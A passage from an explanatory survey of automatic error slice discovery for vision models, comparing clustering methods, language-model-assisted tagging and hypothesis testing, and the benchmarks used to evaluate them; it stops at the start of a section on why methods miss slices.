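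Each test image has one influence for every training image, which is too many to cluster. InfEmbed condenses each image into an influence embedding of 100 numbers. The dot product of two embeddings approximates the influence of one image on the other. Wang and colleagues prove that test images with similar embeddings also have similar influences from the whole training set, and group the embeddings with ordinary k-means.

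#### Why errors of one type end up together

For a classifier with a single layer, two images tend to land in the same group if this product is large:

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

Here x and x′ are the ordinary embeddings of the two images, so the last part measures how similar the images' content is. The difference y − p is the correct label minus the classifier's probabilities. If an image shows a pedestrian and the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.2, the difference is (1, 0) − (0.2, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.8).

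The product of this difference with that of another pedestrian missed with the same probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + (−0.8) × (−0.8) = 1.28. The product is only 0.16 with a pedestrian whom the classifier detected with a probability of 0.9, and −1.28 with a false alarm at a probability of 0.8. If all the images have equally similar content, the missed pedestrians therefore cluster together, apart from the false alarms. Domino needs a tuned weight, γ, to achieve this, while in InfEmbed it follows from the definition of influence.

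#### Tracing a group to training images

InfEmbed can also list a group's "opponents", the training images that most increased its loss. Wang and colleagues tested this on X-rays used to estimate bone age. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of one age group and left the test images unchanged. The classifier learned to rely on the mark and failed on test images of that age group. InfEmbed found the failing group each time, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the mark.

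On ImageNet, it put vine snakes and analogue clocks in one group, an unexpected pairing. A person who saw only the group would struggle to say what its images had in common. The opponents all showed clock hands, which resemble thin snakes. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the classifier without the opponents.

InfEmbed needs the training images and access to the classifier's parameters, which a customer of a commercial vision system rarely has, while Domino needs only the classifier's answers. Most of InfEmbed's computing time goes into approximating the Hessian, and the clustering itself takes almost no time. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by using only the last layers of the network, which still contain 8.9 million parameters. The developer must also work out which feature of the opponents was harmful.

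### Measuring coherence without known slices

Researchers usually judge whether a group is coherent by comparing it with slices that somebody has already labelled. They can't do this for failures that nobody has labelled, and finding those is the main reason to use slice discovery. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a measure of coherence that doesn't need such labels.

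They assume that images lie on a manifold, a curved surface within the embedding space. The same problem arises on a globe, where a straight line through the earth is shorter than any route a traveller could take. To follow the surface, they link each image to its k nearest neighbours and ignore all longer distances. Compactness is then

compactness = number of links that start and end inside the slice ÷ number of images in the slice

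Suppose k is 10 and a slice has 50 images, so 500 links start inside it. If 300 of these also end inside it, the compactness is 6. A random 5% of the dataset would score about 0.5, because about 5% of its links would end inside it. The whole dataset would always score 10, the maximum, so only slices of the same size can be compared directly.

Yu and colleagues tested compactness by dividing the celebrity photographs in CelebA into slices by hair colour and sex. A slice such as "blond men" should be more coherent than "men" or "blond people". Compactness rose every time they moved from a broad slice to a narrower one, while variance, a common measure of spread, sometimes rose when it should have fallen.

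High compactness shows that the images have similar embeddings, but a person may not be able to name what the images share. A slice defined by a property that the embeddings barely reflect, such as a dirty lens, will look incoherent by this measure.

#### Searching for compact slices directly

Yu and colleagues also built a discovery method, MCSD, around this measure. It maximises

Σᵢ sᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢsⱼqᵢⱼ

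where sᵢ, between 0 and 1, records how far image i belongs to the slice, lᵢ is its loss, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is one of image i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards errors and the second rewards links inside the slice. The values of sᵢ may add up to no more than a chosen share of the dataset, since the method could otherwise raise the total by including everything.

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much links count relative to loss. Suppose MCSD can choose either 20 scattered errors, with a total loss of 60 and 20 links among them, or 20 night photographs, with a total loss of 40 and 160 links. The scattered errors score 60 + 20λ and the night photographs score 40 + 160λ, so MCSD chooses the night photographs if λ is above about 0.14.

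Because MCSD uses the loss instead of the classifier's probabilities, it also works for detectors. Yu and colleagues applied it to a detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of about 80,000 driving scenes. The detector's average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, was 71.4% for pedestrians overall and 53.8% in the slice MCSD found. The example images from this slice were all taken at night, while those with the highest loss showed no obvious pattern. Counting the night images in the whole slice would give stronger evidence than a few examples.

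The results on chest X-rays were harder to use. For patients with a disease, the example images from the failing slice were all frontal views, but most chest X-rays are frontal, so this hardly narrows down the cause. For healthy patients, the example images were all side views, which is more informative.

MCSD's slices were more compact than those of Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot in all of these image collections where Yu and colleagues compared them, as expected, since only MCSD maximises compactness. For blond people in CelebA, Spotlight's slice had lower accuracy than MCSD's (26.3% compared with 33.8%) but was less compact. Yu and colleagues prefer MCSD's slice because a developer can interpret a compact slice more easily. Their example images from MCSD's slice all show men.

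### What each choice saves and loses

| Method | Embedding | How errors affect the groups | Access to the tested system | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The classifier's own | Loss can be added as another number | Embeddings | Number of dimensions |
| Spotlight | The classifier's own | The region moves towards high loss | Embeddings and loss | Minimum size |
| Domino | CLIP or another external network | Labels and answers, weighted by γ | Answers | γ, number of groups |
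| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own | Confidence, weighted by w | Embeddings and confidence | w |
| InfEmbed | Influence embeddings | Gradients reflect the type and size of each error | Parameters and training images | Number of groups, or a size and accuracy rule |
| MCSD | CLIP or another external network | Loss, balanced against compactness by λ | Loss | λ, maximum size |

#### The classifier's own embedding or an external one

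The classifier's embedding needs no extra computation because the classifier already produces it, and it works for any kind of image the classifier can handle. It also tends to reflect whatever the classifier relies on, such as chest drains.

The weakness of the classifier's own embedding is that training may have removed some differences between images. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's clustering on different embeddings. On photographs, CLIP and another external network each found the failing slices considerably more accurately than the classifier's own embedding. The gap was much smaller for slices caused by a misleading correlation, where the classifier represents the relevant property.

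Plumb and colleagues, however, found that on drawings of squares, circles and text, Domino recovered 80% of the failing slices with the classifier's own embedding and 64% with CLIP's. CLIP's embeddings may separate the shapes badly because it learned from captioned web pictures, most of which look more like photographs than like these drawings.

An external network therefore has to suit the images. For chest X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own network on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, using 70% of the patients in a large public collection. This avoids the need for attribute labels but requires tens of thousands of reports. An embedding shared by images and text also lets Domino suggest a description of each group. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that networks trained on web data may reflect social biases, which could make failures on some groups of people harder to find.

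#### How many groups?

A method that forms too few groups merges separate failures. If one group combines pedestrians at night with pedestrians in snow, a developer may see no common property and discard the group. Plumb and colleagues found that merging explained a large part of every method's failures. For PlaneSpot, 57% of the images in the slices it missed belonged to groups that combined several failing slices. In the maps for eight of the ten worst cases, a person could easily see the slices as separate clusters, so the merging happened in the clustering step rather than in the compression before it.

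Using too many groups can split one failure across several of them. A classifier for neckties did badly on ties without people, but photographs of cats wearing ties lay in a separate part of the map. A developer who saw only that group would conclude that cats were the problem and might collect the wrong training images. Someone who compares the groups can still recognise the broader pattern, but patterns are difficult to recognise once a program has merged two unrelated failures. Too many groups therefore do less harm than too few, but they take longer to review.

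PlaneSpot chooses the number automatically with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = number of parameters × ln(number of images) − 2 × log-likelihood

The method chooses the number of groups that gives the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). If each Gaussian in three dimensions can take any shape, one more group adds ten parameters: three for its centre, six for its spread and one for its share of the images. With 1,000 images, this adds 69 to the BIC's penalty for parameters, so the extra group lowers the BIC only if it increases the log-likelihood by at least 35. A handful of failures may not increase it that much, however serious they are. The BIC measures how well the Gaussians fit the points, not whether a person can describe the groups.

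InfEmbed-Rule, a variant of InfEmbed, lets the developer define what counts as a problem group instead of choosing the number of clusters. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues looked for groups of at least 25 images with an accuracy of 40% or less. The program divided the images into three clusters and kept dividing each one until it met the rule or became too small. It returned 25 groups containing 954 images, and the classifier had got 35% of those images right. The rule is easy to understand, but repeated splitting can also produce low-accuracy groups by separating errors from similar images that the classifier got right.

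#### How small may a group be?

A minimum size prevents a method from reporting a few unlucky or mislabelled images as a slice, but it also hides rare failures. Suppose 50 of 10,000 photographs show people in reflective clothing, and their average loss is 3. A minimum of 2% forces Spotlight to cover the equivalent of 200 images, so it must include about 150 others. If those others have an average loss of 0.3, the region's average falls to just under 1. Any 200 photographs that resemble each other and have an average loss of 1.2 would score higher, although the classifier does far worse on reflective clothing.

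On the tuning sets, Spotlight recovered 88% of the failing slices with a minimum group size of 1% or 2%, but only about half with 0.5% or 4%. The two best settings had markedly different success on slices that took five, six or seven properties to describe, and Plumb and colleagues conclude that a single setting may not find every failure in one classifier. They could discover this only because they had created the failures themselves. A developer with real photographs has no list of known failures to check against, and may have to run the search with several minimum sizes and review the groups from each.

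## Can language and vision-language models take over the annotators' work?

After running a clustering method, a developer still has to look through every group and work out what its images have in common. Language and vision-language models can do part of this work. Some methods use them to name finished groups, some to label every image before the search begins, and some to propose possible failures that a program then tests. When a method uses the model determines which failures it can find and what people still have to do.

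### Naming groups after the search

To describe a group, Domino picks the phrases whose CLIP embeddings lie closest to the average embedding of the group's images.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, describe a direction in this space instead of a group. Their method handles one class at a time, for example faces labelled "old":

1. Run the classifier on held-out images of the class and record which ones it gets right.
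2. Compute the CLIP embedding of each image and fit the flat boundary that best separates right answers from wrong ones.
3. Take the direction perpendicular to this boundary. The further an image lies towards the wrong side, the harder it probably was for the classifier.
4. Write a reference caption that fits the whole class, such as "a photo of a person", and many specific ones, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache".
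5. Subtract the reference caption's embedding from each specific one, and choose the caption whose difference points most nearly in the direction of failure.

The subtraction removes what the two captions have in common, leaving only the moustache. The boundary also measures how consistent the errors are. If it separates right from wrong answers well on images not used to fit it, the errors follow a simple pattern.

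Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones on photographs in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images the method flagged as errors. In another test, they removed most examples of one narrow category, such as beavers, from each of the 20 broad categories in CIFAR-100. The method ranked the right caption first for 80% of the broad categories and in the top two for 95%. But it had only five captions to choose from each time, one for each narrow category, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. With real failures, somebody has to write the candidate captions, and the method cannot identify a property that none of them mentions.

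Descriptions added afterwards can also be vague or absurd. Chen and colleagues show a photograph of a van that Domino described with little more than "van" and "delivery", and they cite "a photo of setup by banana" from earlier research.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, attribute the difficulty of describing clusters to the embedding space. They measured the distances between CLIP embeddings of CelebA photographs. Two photographs that shared at least five recorded properties were farther apart than two random ones 34% of the time, and two that shared at least seven were farther apart 25% of the time. A cluster based on distance will therefore leave out many images with the property linked to failure and include others without it, so no short phrase will describe the cluster accurately.

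### Tagging every image before the search

PRIME starts with the words. It works as follows:

1. The Recognize Anything Model, a network trained on captioned images, lists what each image contains, such as "orange", "grass" and "zoo" for a photograph of a fox.
2. For each class, PRIME drops the rare tags, which leaves about 100.
3. It calculates the classifier's accuracy on every combination of up to four tags.
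4. It reports a combination if enough images have all of its tags (at least 30 in one experiment), if accuracy on them is far below the class average (at least 30 percentage points), and if every tag is necessary. In a set of three, a tag is necessary if accuracy rises by at least 5 points without it.

A classifier for 17 kinds of animal correctly identified 86% of apes but only 42% of the photographs tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". On new photographs, its accuracy was 41% with all three tags, 55–56% with any two, and 69–73% with only one. A method that examined only single tags would have found a much milder problem.

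A hundred tags allow about four million combinations for each class. Most match too few images to be considered, but a search this wide will still find some combinations with low accuracy just by chance, so the check on new images is important. PRIME found 132 combinations for the animal classifier in under five minutes, and about 86% still lowered accuracy by at least 25 points on images not used in the search.

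Even a precise description may need interpretation. The classifier was right on 90% of cats but only 29% of those tagged "tiger" and "walk". The tagging model may have mistaken striped cats for tigers, or the photographs may show tigers that were wrongly labelled "cat", and someone has to look at them to find out.

PRIME also tests only tags that are present. The classifier in the chest-drain study failed when the drain was missing, and a list of visible objects would not record its absence.

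#### Attributes with fixed values

A tag such as "grass" is either listed for an image or not, while an attribute such as "lighting" has a value for every image. HiBug, an earlier system by two of the three people behind HiBug2, prompts a language model for attributes in general terms. The resulting attributes mostly concern the main object and can be ambiguous. The values under "wheel", for example, mix shapes with colours.

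HiBug2, also circulated as DebugAgent, uses a version of GPT that accepts images. It prompts GPT to describe how pairs of images from the dataset differ and, separately, what might make the task difficult. It then fixes a list of permitted values for each attribute, including "not visible", and GPT assigns one to every image. For the van, the attributes included damage, visibility, background clutter and sharpness as well as colour. Finally, HiBug2 searches for combinations of values with high error.

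The output can be overwhelming. On photographs of five kinds of bear, Chen and colleagues counted 1,086 three-attribute slices on which a ResNet-18 was at least 20 points less accurate than overall. One suggests that the classifier confuses white teddy bears with polar bears, which a developer can act on. But a slice can have as few as ten images, and if a classifier is right 78% of the time, about one in twenty sets of ten would fall at least 20 points below that average by chance. Many of the slices must also overlap, since a photograph with ten attributes belongs to 120 combinations of three.

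HiBug2 can also propose slices that might fail but are missing from the test set, either by replacing one value in a failing combination with a similar one or by prompting GPT for difficult combinations. In all three tasks the researchers tested, performance on the proposed slices was lower than average, by between 7.6% and 64.6%. They could measure this only because they had images of those slices.

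### Proposing failures and testing them

#### LADDER

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, give a language model written evidence about the errors and ask it for explanations. For one class, such as X-rays with a pneumothorax, the steps are:

1. Translate the classifier's embeddings into the space of a vision-language model, so that the program can compare them with sentences.
2. Subtract the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones.
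3. Search a collection of captions or medical reports for the sentences closest to this difference. They describe what the successes have and the errors lack.
4. Give the top 100 or 200 sentences to a language model, which proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on and writes several test sentences for each.
5. Measure how closely each image matches the test sentences. If the images that match poorly have an error rate at least 10 points above the average for the class, report them as a failing slice.

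Step 2 looks for what the errors lack, so LADDER can detect that the chest drain is missing from them. On CXR-14, the collection used in the original chest-drain study, many of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest drains, and the language model proposed the drains as an explanation. The sentences came from reports at another hospital, so the tested images don't need reports of their own. The language model handled only text, and using it cost about $28 in total.

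The classifier detected about 98% of the pneumothoraces that LADDER matched to chest tubes and 31% of the others. This gap may be exaggerated because LADDER computes the match from the tested classifier's own embedding. If the embedding barely reflects a tube, LADDER may count the X-ray as having none. In a separate comparison, Ghosh and colleagues report 60.3% for an ordinary classifier on pneumothorax patients without tubes, but that figure may not use the same measure as the 31%.

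LADDER was also better at finding known slices. Its precision at 10 on medical images was about 50% higher than that of Domino and Facts, another clustering method.

Technical records can replace captions. When Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model the data stored with mammograms, it proposed age as an explanation. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients over 70 and the rest. The recorded ages confirmed this, so the result did not depend on a model's reading of the images.

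#### GH-ESD

*GH-ESD*, by a team at Apple, also proposes failures before testing them, but its hypotheses concern individual objects and regions instead of whole images. Some hypotheses, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", come from a language model that receives only a description of the task. For others, a vision-language model describes regions in a sample of images, and a language model turns recurring features into hypotheses.

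The vision-language model then answers a yes-or-no question about each region. GH-ESD applies the softmax function to the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" and uses the probability of "yes" as a matching score. If the hypothesis describes a real failure, errors should become more frequent as the matching score rises. GH-ESD sorts the regions that score above 0.5, fits a line to the errors in successive stretches of the list, and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. For example, if the error rate rises from 20% at a score of 0.6 to 50% at 0.9, the slope is 1.

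Picking the steepest of many short stretches can produce false alarms, since a stretch may contain as few as five regions. But the researchers also tried a rank-correlation test that required statistical significance, and it agreed with the true slices about equally well. The test accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected very distant cars because their errors followed no consistent trend.

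To test the method, the team built a dataset, GESD, from about 12,000 public images. Three experienced researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects instead of boxing them. They defined 21 failing slices for each task, and annotators spent 1,500 hours, or about 36 hours per slice, checking which objects belonged to them. The team then replaced every prediction outside these slices with the right answer, so that only errors in the slices remained. This makes the test easier than real use, where there would also be unrelated errors.

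| Share of top-ranked detections that belong to the true slice | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2, with the same language model | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| HiBug, adapted to objects | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Facts, adapted from whole images | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

GH-ESD's main advantage over HiBug2 is its shorter list of proposed slices, 102 against 3,666. Of GH-ESD's slices, 74% matched a true one, compared with 36% of HiBug2's, and they covered 90% of the true slices, compared with 71%. The researchers attribute the difference to relations that separate tags can't express. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't show that a person is hiding part of the bicycle. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both proposed GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged which descriptions matched true slices.

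Most of the success came from general knowledge. Hypotheses based only on the task description reached a precision at 10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those based on the images and 0.73 for those based on both. A language model can apparently guess much of what makes detection difficult. But computer vision experts defined the true slices, so the dataset may favour failures that an expert would think of over those that would be harder to guess, such as a strange fault in one company's camera.

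#### A model that learns to ask hard questions

Some vision-language models answer any question about an image, and their failures may depend on the question as much as on the picture. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach one model to find questions that another gets wrong. A third model, the verifier, decides whether each question is clear and whether the answer is right. Leaving out scaling factors, the reward is

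reward = novelty × valid × wrong − (1 − valid)

"Valid" is 1 if the question is acceptable, and "wrong" is 1 if the answer is incorrect; each is otherwise 0. Novelty is high if the question differs from earlier successful ones about the same image and starts with unusual words.

On 1,000 photographs, a small model with three billion parameters failed on 48% of the valid questions from the trained questioner, compared with 32% before the questioner was trained. Without the novelty term, the failure rate rose to 67%, but the questioner had settled on a few templates, such as questions that begin "How many". A high failure rate therefore does not show that the questioner searched widely. It also does not estimate how often users would see errors, because the questioner is rewarded for choosing hard questions.

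The researchers tested only models with up to eight billion parameters, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the largest systems. Models of every size had difficulty reading signs and logos, but failures to spot small differences fell from 58% for the smallest model to 12% for the largest tested. A language model sorted the questions into skills, and a developer would have to guess what some of the skill names, such as "connector connectivity", mean.

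### Searching among the model's own concepts

All these methods use other models to explain a model's errors. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that such explanations have no direct connection to how the tested model reached its answer and can import the other models' biases. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts such as "medium size" or "lake", and then choose the class from these predictions alone.

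CB-SLICE switches each concept on or off for the misclassified images and measures how much the model's answer changes. It keeps the most influential concepts for each class and clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts, favouring groups in which the images share both the true and the predicted values. It names each group using the concepts that, if switched, would most change an image's membership.

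The explanation also shows whether the model predicted each concept correctly. In one experiment, a model had to add two handwritten digits, and CB-SLICE found a group in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2. In other groups, the model predicted the concepts correctly but got the final answer wrong, usually when the combination of concepts was rare. In CelebA, for example, blond men without a big nose made up about 1.5% of the men, and the model often classified them as women.

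The table shows precision at 10 and, after the slash, the share of the whole discovered group that belongs to the true slice. All methods analysed the same concept bottleneck model. The last column gives the best competing result for each measure.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land and water birds) | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.25 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.53 |
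| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.72 |
| MNIST-Sum (digits) | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.50 / 0.56 |

CB-SLICE groups only errors, which Konforti and colleagues name as a likely reason for its lead. The results also depend on the setup. On Waterbirds, Domino scored between 0.53 and 0.72 in their tests but a perfect 1.00 in *GH-ESD*. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where few birds appear against the "wrong" background, and chose the number of groups without knowing the true slices.

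The method needs concept labels for training, so annotators still do the work, but at an earlier stage. For Waterbirds, it used 112 existing labels for parts of the bird, plus the background. A developer can build a concept bottleneck on top of an existing network, but a failure that none of the concepts describes will remain unexplained.

### What people still supply

| Method | Work done by models | Work left for people |
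|---|---|---|
| Domino | Choosing phrases for finished groups | Task labels, a stock of phrases, checking the fit |
| Failure directions | Ranking captions | Task labels, reference and candidate captions |
| PRIME | Tagging images | Task labels, thresholds, interpreting the combinations |
| HiBug2 | Choosing and assigning attributes | Task labels, sorting through hundreds of slices |
| LADDER | Proposing attributes and assigning them | Task labels, usually captions or reports, expert validation |
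| GH-ESD | Proposing hypotheses and matching them to objects | Task labels with boxes or outlines, a task description |
| CB-SLICE | Predicting concepts | Task labels, concept labels |
| Trained questioner | Asking questions and judging answers | Images, a sample of judgements to check the verifier |

Only the trained questioner needs no task labels, because the verifier supplies the correct answers. Apple's working version of GH-ESD involves more human work than the table shows, since users discuss possible failures with the program and choose which hypotheses to test.

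### How fast, how cheap and how accurate?

Using models instead of annotators saves a great deal of time. *GH-ESD* compares three models that match hypotheses to images. The table applies their speeds to the earlier example of nine yes-or-no questions about 10,000 photographs. The times for people assume one answer per question.

| Annotator | 1,000 answers | 90,000 answers | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
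| People | 22–58 minutes | 32–87 hours | Not measured |
| SigLIP, with embeddings already computed | 0.1 seconds | 9 seconds | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on one A100 chip | 10 seconds | 15 minutes | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, ten requests at a time | 5 minutes | 7.5 hours | 0.71 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B can run on a single data-centre chip. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the 90,000 answers cost about 50 cents, compared with an estimated €145 to €390 in wages for human annotators. Paying more for the model that proposes the hypotheses brought little benefit, as precision ranged only from 0.67 to 0.69 across Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

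Accuracy is harder to judge from these figures. Precision at 10 covers only the ten images that a method ranks highest, while an error rate for a slice requires correct labels for all of its images, including the unclear ones. Results also depend on how the question is worded. On part of the Apple team's benchmark, scores based on "yes" and "no" had an average precision of 0.47. This fell to 0.23 when the researchers asked the model for a number instead, and to 0.18 when they allowed "not sure" as an answer.

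Jain, Yang and colleagues compared a more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, with crowd workers, five for each example. Gemini agreed with them on 80% of 2,000 judgements about whether a question was valid and on 75% of 1,200 judgements about whether an answer was wrong. The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because if Gemini and the workers each accepted five questions in six, they would agree 72% of the time by chance. The 75% means more, because nearly half the answers were wrong, so chance agreement would be close to 50%. Still, one disagreement in four is too many for a model meant to supply the reference labels. These judgements are also harder than most attribute labelling, so the figures don't show how well Gemini would recognise snow or a pair of glasses.

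### Unfamiliar images

General vision-language models learn mostly from everyday pictures, so their labels are least reliable on specialist images, for which expert annotators cost the most. Ghosh and colleagues therefore used sentences from radiology texts and CLIP-like models trained on chest X-rays and mammograms.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a model could write the text LADDER uses. For everyday photographs, descriptions from a general model worked about as well as captions. For chest X-rays, radiologists' reports gave better results than text from two specialised models. Mammography and dermatology lack good models of this kind, so hospitals still depend on physicians' text in those fields. Clinicians also have to validate LADDER's findings before anyone uses them to repair a classifier, and the researchers concede that this step is subjective.

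### Errors that two models share

Chen and colleagues argue that occasional wrong tags do little harm, because a few misplaced images hardly change a slice's average. This is true if the tagging errors are unrelated to the tested system's errors.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 street photographs show a pedestrian in dark clothing. A classifier misses the pedestrian in 50 of them and makes 45 errors on the other 900 photographs, so its error rate is 50% on this slice and 9.5% overall. If the tagging model fails to tag 20 of the 100 at random, 80 images remain in the slice, with about 40 errors, and the error rate is still about 50%.

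But the tagging model may miss the same people that the classifier misses. If it overlooks 40 of the 50 pedestrians that the classifier missed and no others, those 40 errors drop out of the slice, leaving 60 images and 10 errors. The slice's error rate then appears to be 17%, less than 8 points above the average, and HiBug2's 20-point rule would discard it.

Chen and colleagues have evidence that vision systems often share weaknesses. They listed the worst-performing tenth of slices for each of four detectors, and the lists overlapped by 86% on average. They conclude that some images are inherently difficult, which makes it plausible that a tagging model would struggle with them too. For three classifiers, the overlap was only 31%, so the risk of shared weaknesses depends on the task.

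The trained questioner faces the same problem when its verifier and the tested model come from the same family, as they did in the main experiment. If both misread a sign in the same way, the verifier marks the answer as correct, and the questioner learns not to ask about such signs. The researchers used Gemini for the final evaluation, which protects the reported failure rates from this shared error but cannot recover the questions that training has discouraged.

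The Apple team expects its trend test to filter out false matches, because they should not produce a steady rise in errors. But the test does not filter them out when the same difficulty affects both models. If blur makes the vision-language model more likely to report a reflective vest and also makes the detector miss people, errors will rise with the matching score even if vests don't make detection harder.

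Konforti and colleagues avoid a second model by using the tested model's own concepts, but they need correct concept labels to tell which predictions are wrong. For any other method, people can check for shared errors by labelling a random sample of images without seeing the model's tags. The sample needs to include images in which the model found nothing, because those images contain the pedestrians it overlooked.

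## How many real failures do the automatic methods find?

To count the failures a discovery method finds, a researcher has to know which failures exist. That takes exact labels for every property that might matter, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. Even CelebA's 40 labeled properties are not enough, because a classifier may fail on something nobody labeled.

Some early evaluations measured only the size and error rate of the groups a method returned. Plumb and colleagues object that a random sample of misclassified images also has a high error rate, even though the images may have nothing in common. Most researchers now train a classifier to fail on a slice they choose, withhold the slice labels from the discovery method, and check whether any of its groups matches the slice.

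### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large test of this kind to evaluate Domino. It has 1,235 trained models: 984 for photographs, 221 for chest X-rays and 30 for EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. The planted failures have the three causes described earlier:

- For rare slices, the researchers reduced a subcategory to between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For misleading correlations, they chose training images in which another property had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with the task label.
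- For wrong labels, they corrupted between 1% and 30% of the labels in the slice.

The benchmark includes only models that fell short on the slice by the 10-point margin. The definition allows several failing slices per model, but Plumb and colleagues describe the benchmark as planting only one in each.

Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the 1,235 cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A slice counts as found if the precision of the best-matching group exceeds a threshold. The formal definition doesn't specify that threshold, so the 36% is hard to compare with success rates from other studies. The main measure was precision at 10, which checks only a group's ten top-ranked images.

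This measure can score a method too highly. In examples that Plumb and colleagues take from the Domino paper, the planted slice was "people wearing glasses", but the group showed men wearing glasses. For "smiling people", it showed smiling women. Every image belongs to the right slice, yet a developer could wrongly conclude that the classifier treats men and women differently. The measure also ignores the other groups, so returning many useless ones doesn't lower a method's score.

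The measure can also be too strict, because a trained model may have real failures that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore simulated models that gave random answers, so that errors outside the slice followed no pattern. For photographs, these models were right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it. Discovery often worked better on the simulated models. Hidden failures in the trained models may explain part of the difference, but the simulated models probably also had larger gaps in accuracy.

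Domino's descriptions were right about as often as its groups were. On photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of slices with wrong labels. The right name was in the top ten about half the time, but a developer would still have to work out which of the ten it was.

### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues wanted a test without hidden failures, so they had a program draw the images. In their benchmark, SpotCheck, each image shows some combination of squares, rectangles, circles and text, and a ResNet-18 predicts whether there is a square. Six to eight properties of the images, such as the colour of the circle or noise in the background, each take one of two values at random.

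A failing slice is a combination of five to seven properties, such as an orange striped square with text on a noisy background. The researchers mislabeled every training image in the slice but kept the test labels correct. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices and almost always wrong inside them, which left little room for other systematic failures. The main experiment used 100 classifiers with one to three failing slices each. Every discovery method received the test images that contained squares and could return up to ten groups.

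#### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

A group belongs to a slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice. A method has found a slice if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. The two scores are then

discovery rate = failing slices found ÷ all failing slices

false discovery rate = groups that belong to no failing slice ÷ all groups considered

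Suppose the street classifier fails on 40 photographs taken at night and on 50 daytime photographs of people in reflective clothing. A method returns three groups that share no images:

- Group A has 20 images, 18 of them taken at night (90%).
- Group B has 20 images, 16 of them taken at night (80%).
- Group C has 30 images, 15 of which show reflective clothing (50%).

A and B both belong to the night slice and together contain 34 of its 40 images (85%), so the method has found that slice. C belongs to neither slice, so the discovery rate is 1 in 2 and the false discovery rate is 1 in 3.

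Several groups can jointly count as covering a slice, because a developer who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can combine them. Plumb and colleagues calculated the false discovery rate from only as many groups at the top of the list as the discovery rate required, and they left out classifiers for which a method found nothing. A developer who reads all ten groups may therefore find a larger share of them useless than this rate suggests.

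#### Results on drawings and photographs

| Method | Drawings: discovery rate | Drawings: false discovery rate | COCO photographs: discovery rate | Bird photographs: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

PlaneSpot did best on the drawings, but the same team designed both PlaneSpot and the test. Domino's result was partly due to CLIP, which works less well on these drawings than on photographs.

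For the second experiment, Plumb and colleagues used photographs from COCO. The classifiers had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted slices were either broad, such as "zebras", or narrow, such as "elephants with people" or "bicycles without a backpack". Wrong training labels did not always produce the intended failure, so the researchers kept only the 65 of 90 classifiers whose recall was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted slice than outside.

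They also lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. All four discovery rates still fell sharply, and Spotlight found only about one slice in seven. The failures were probably harder to find because the classifiers still handled some images in the slices correctly. Sometimes the classifier may have failed on only part of the planted slice, so a method that found exactly that part could count as missing the slice.

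Nobody can calculate a false discovery rate for these classifiers, because they probably have natural failures as well as planted ones. A group that matches no planted slice may reflect a natural failure.

The bird photographs come from OpenImages, another large public collection. Nearly 50 classifiers were trained to distinguish birds from other animals, using wrong labels for one to three kinds of bird, such as chickens. The discovery rates are higher than on COCO, but all the slices were broad, and a method had to cover only 30% of a slice. The rates for PlaneSpot, Domino and Spotlight are too close for their ranking to mean much.

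### Why methods miss slices

#### Several failures at once

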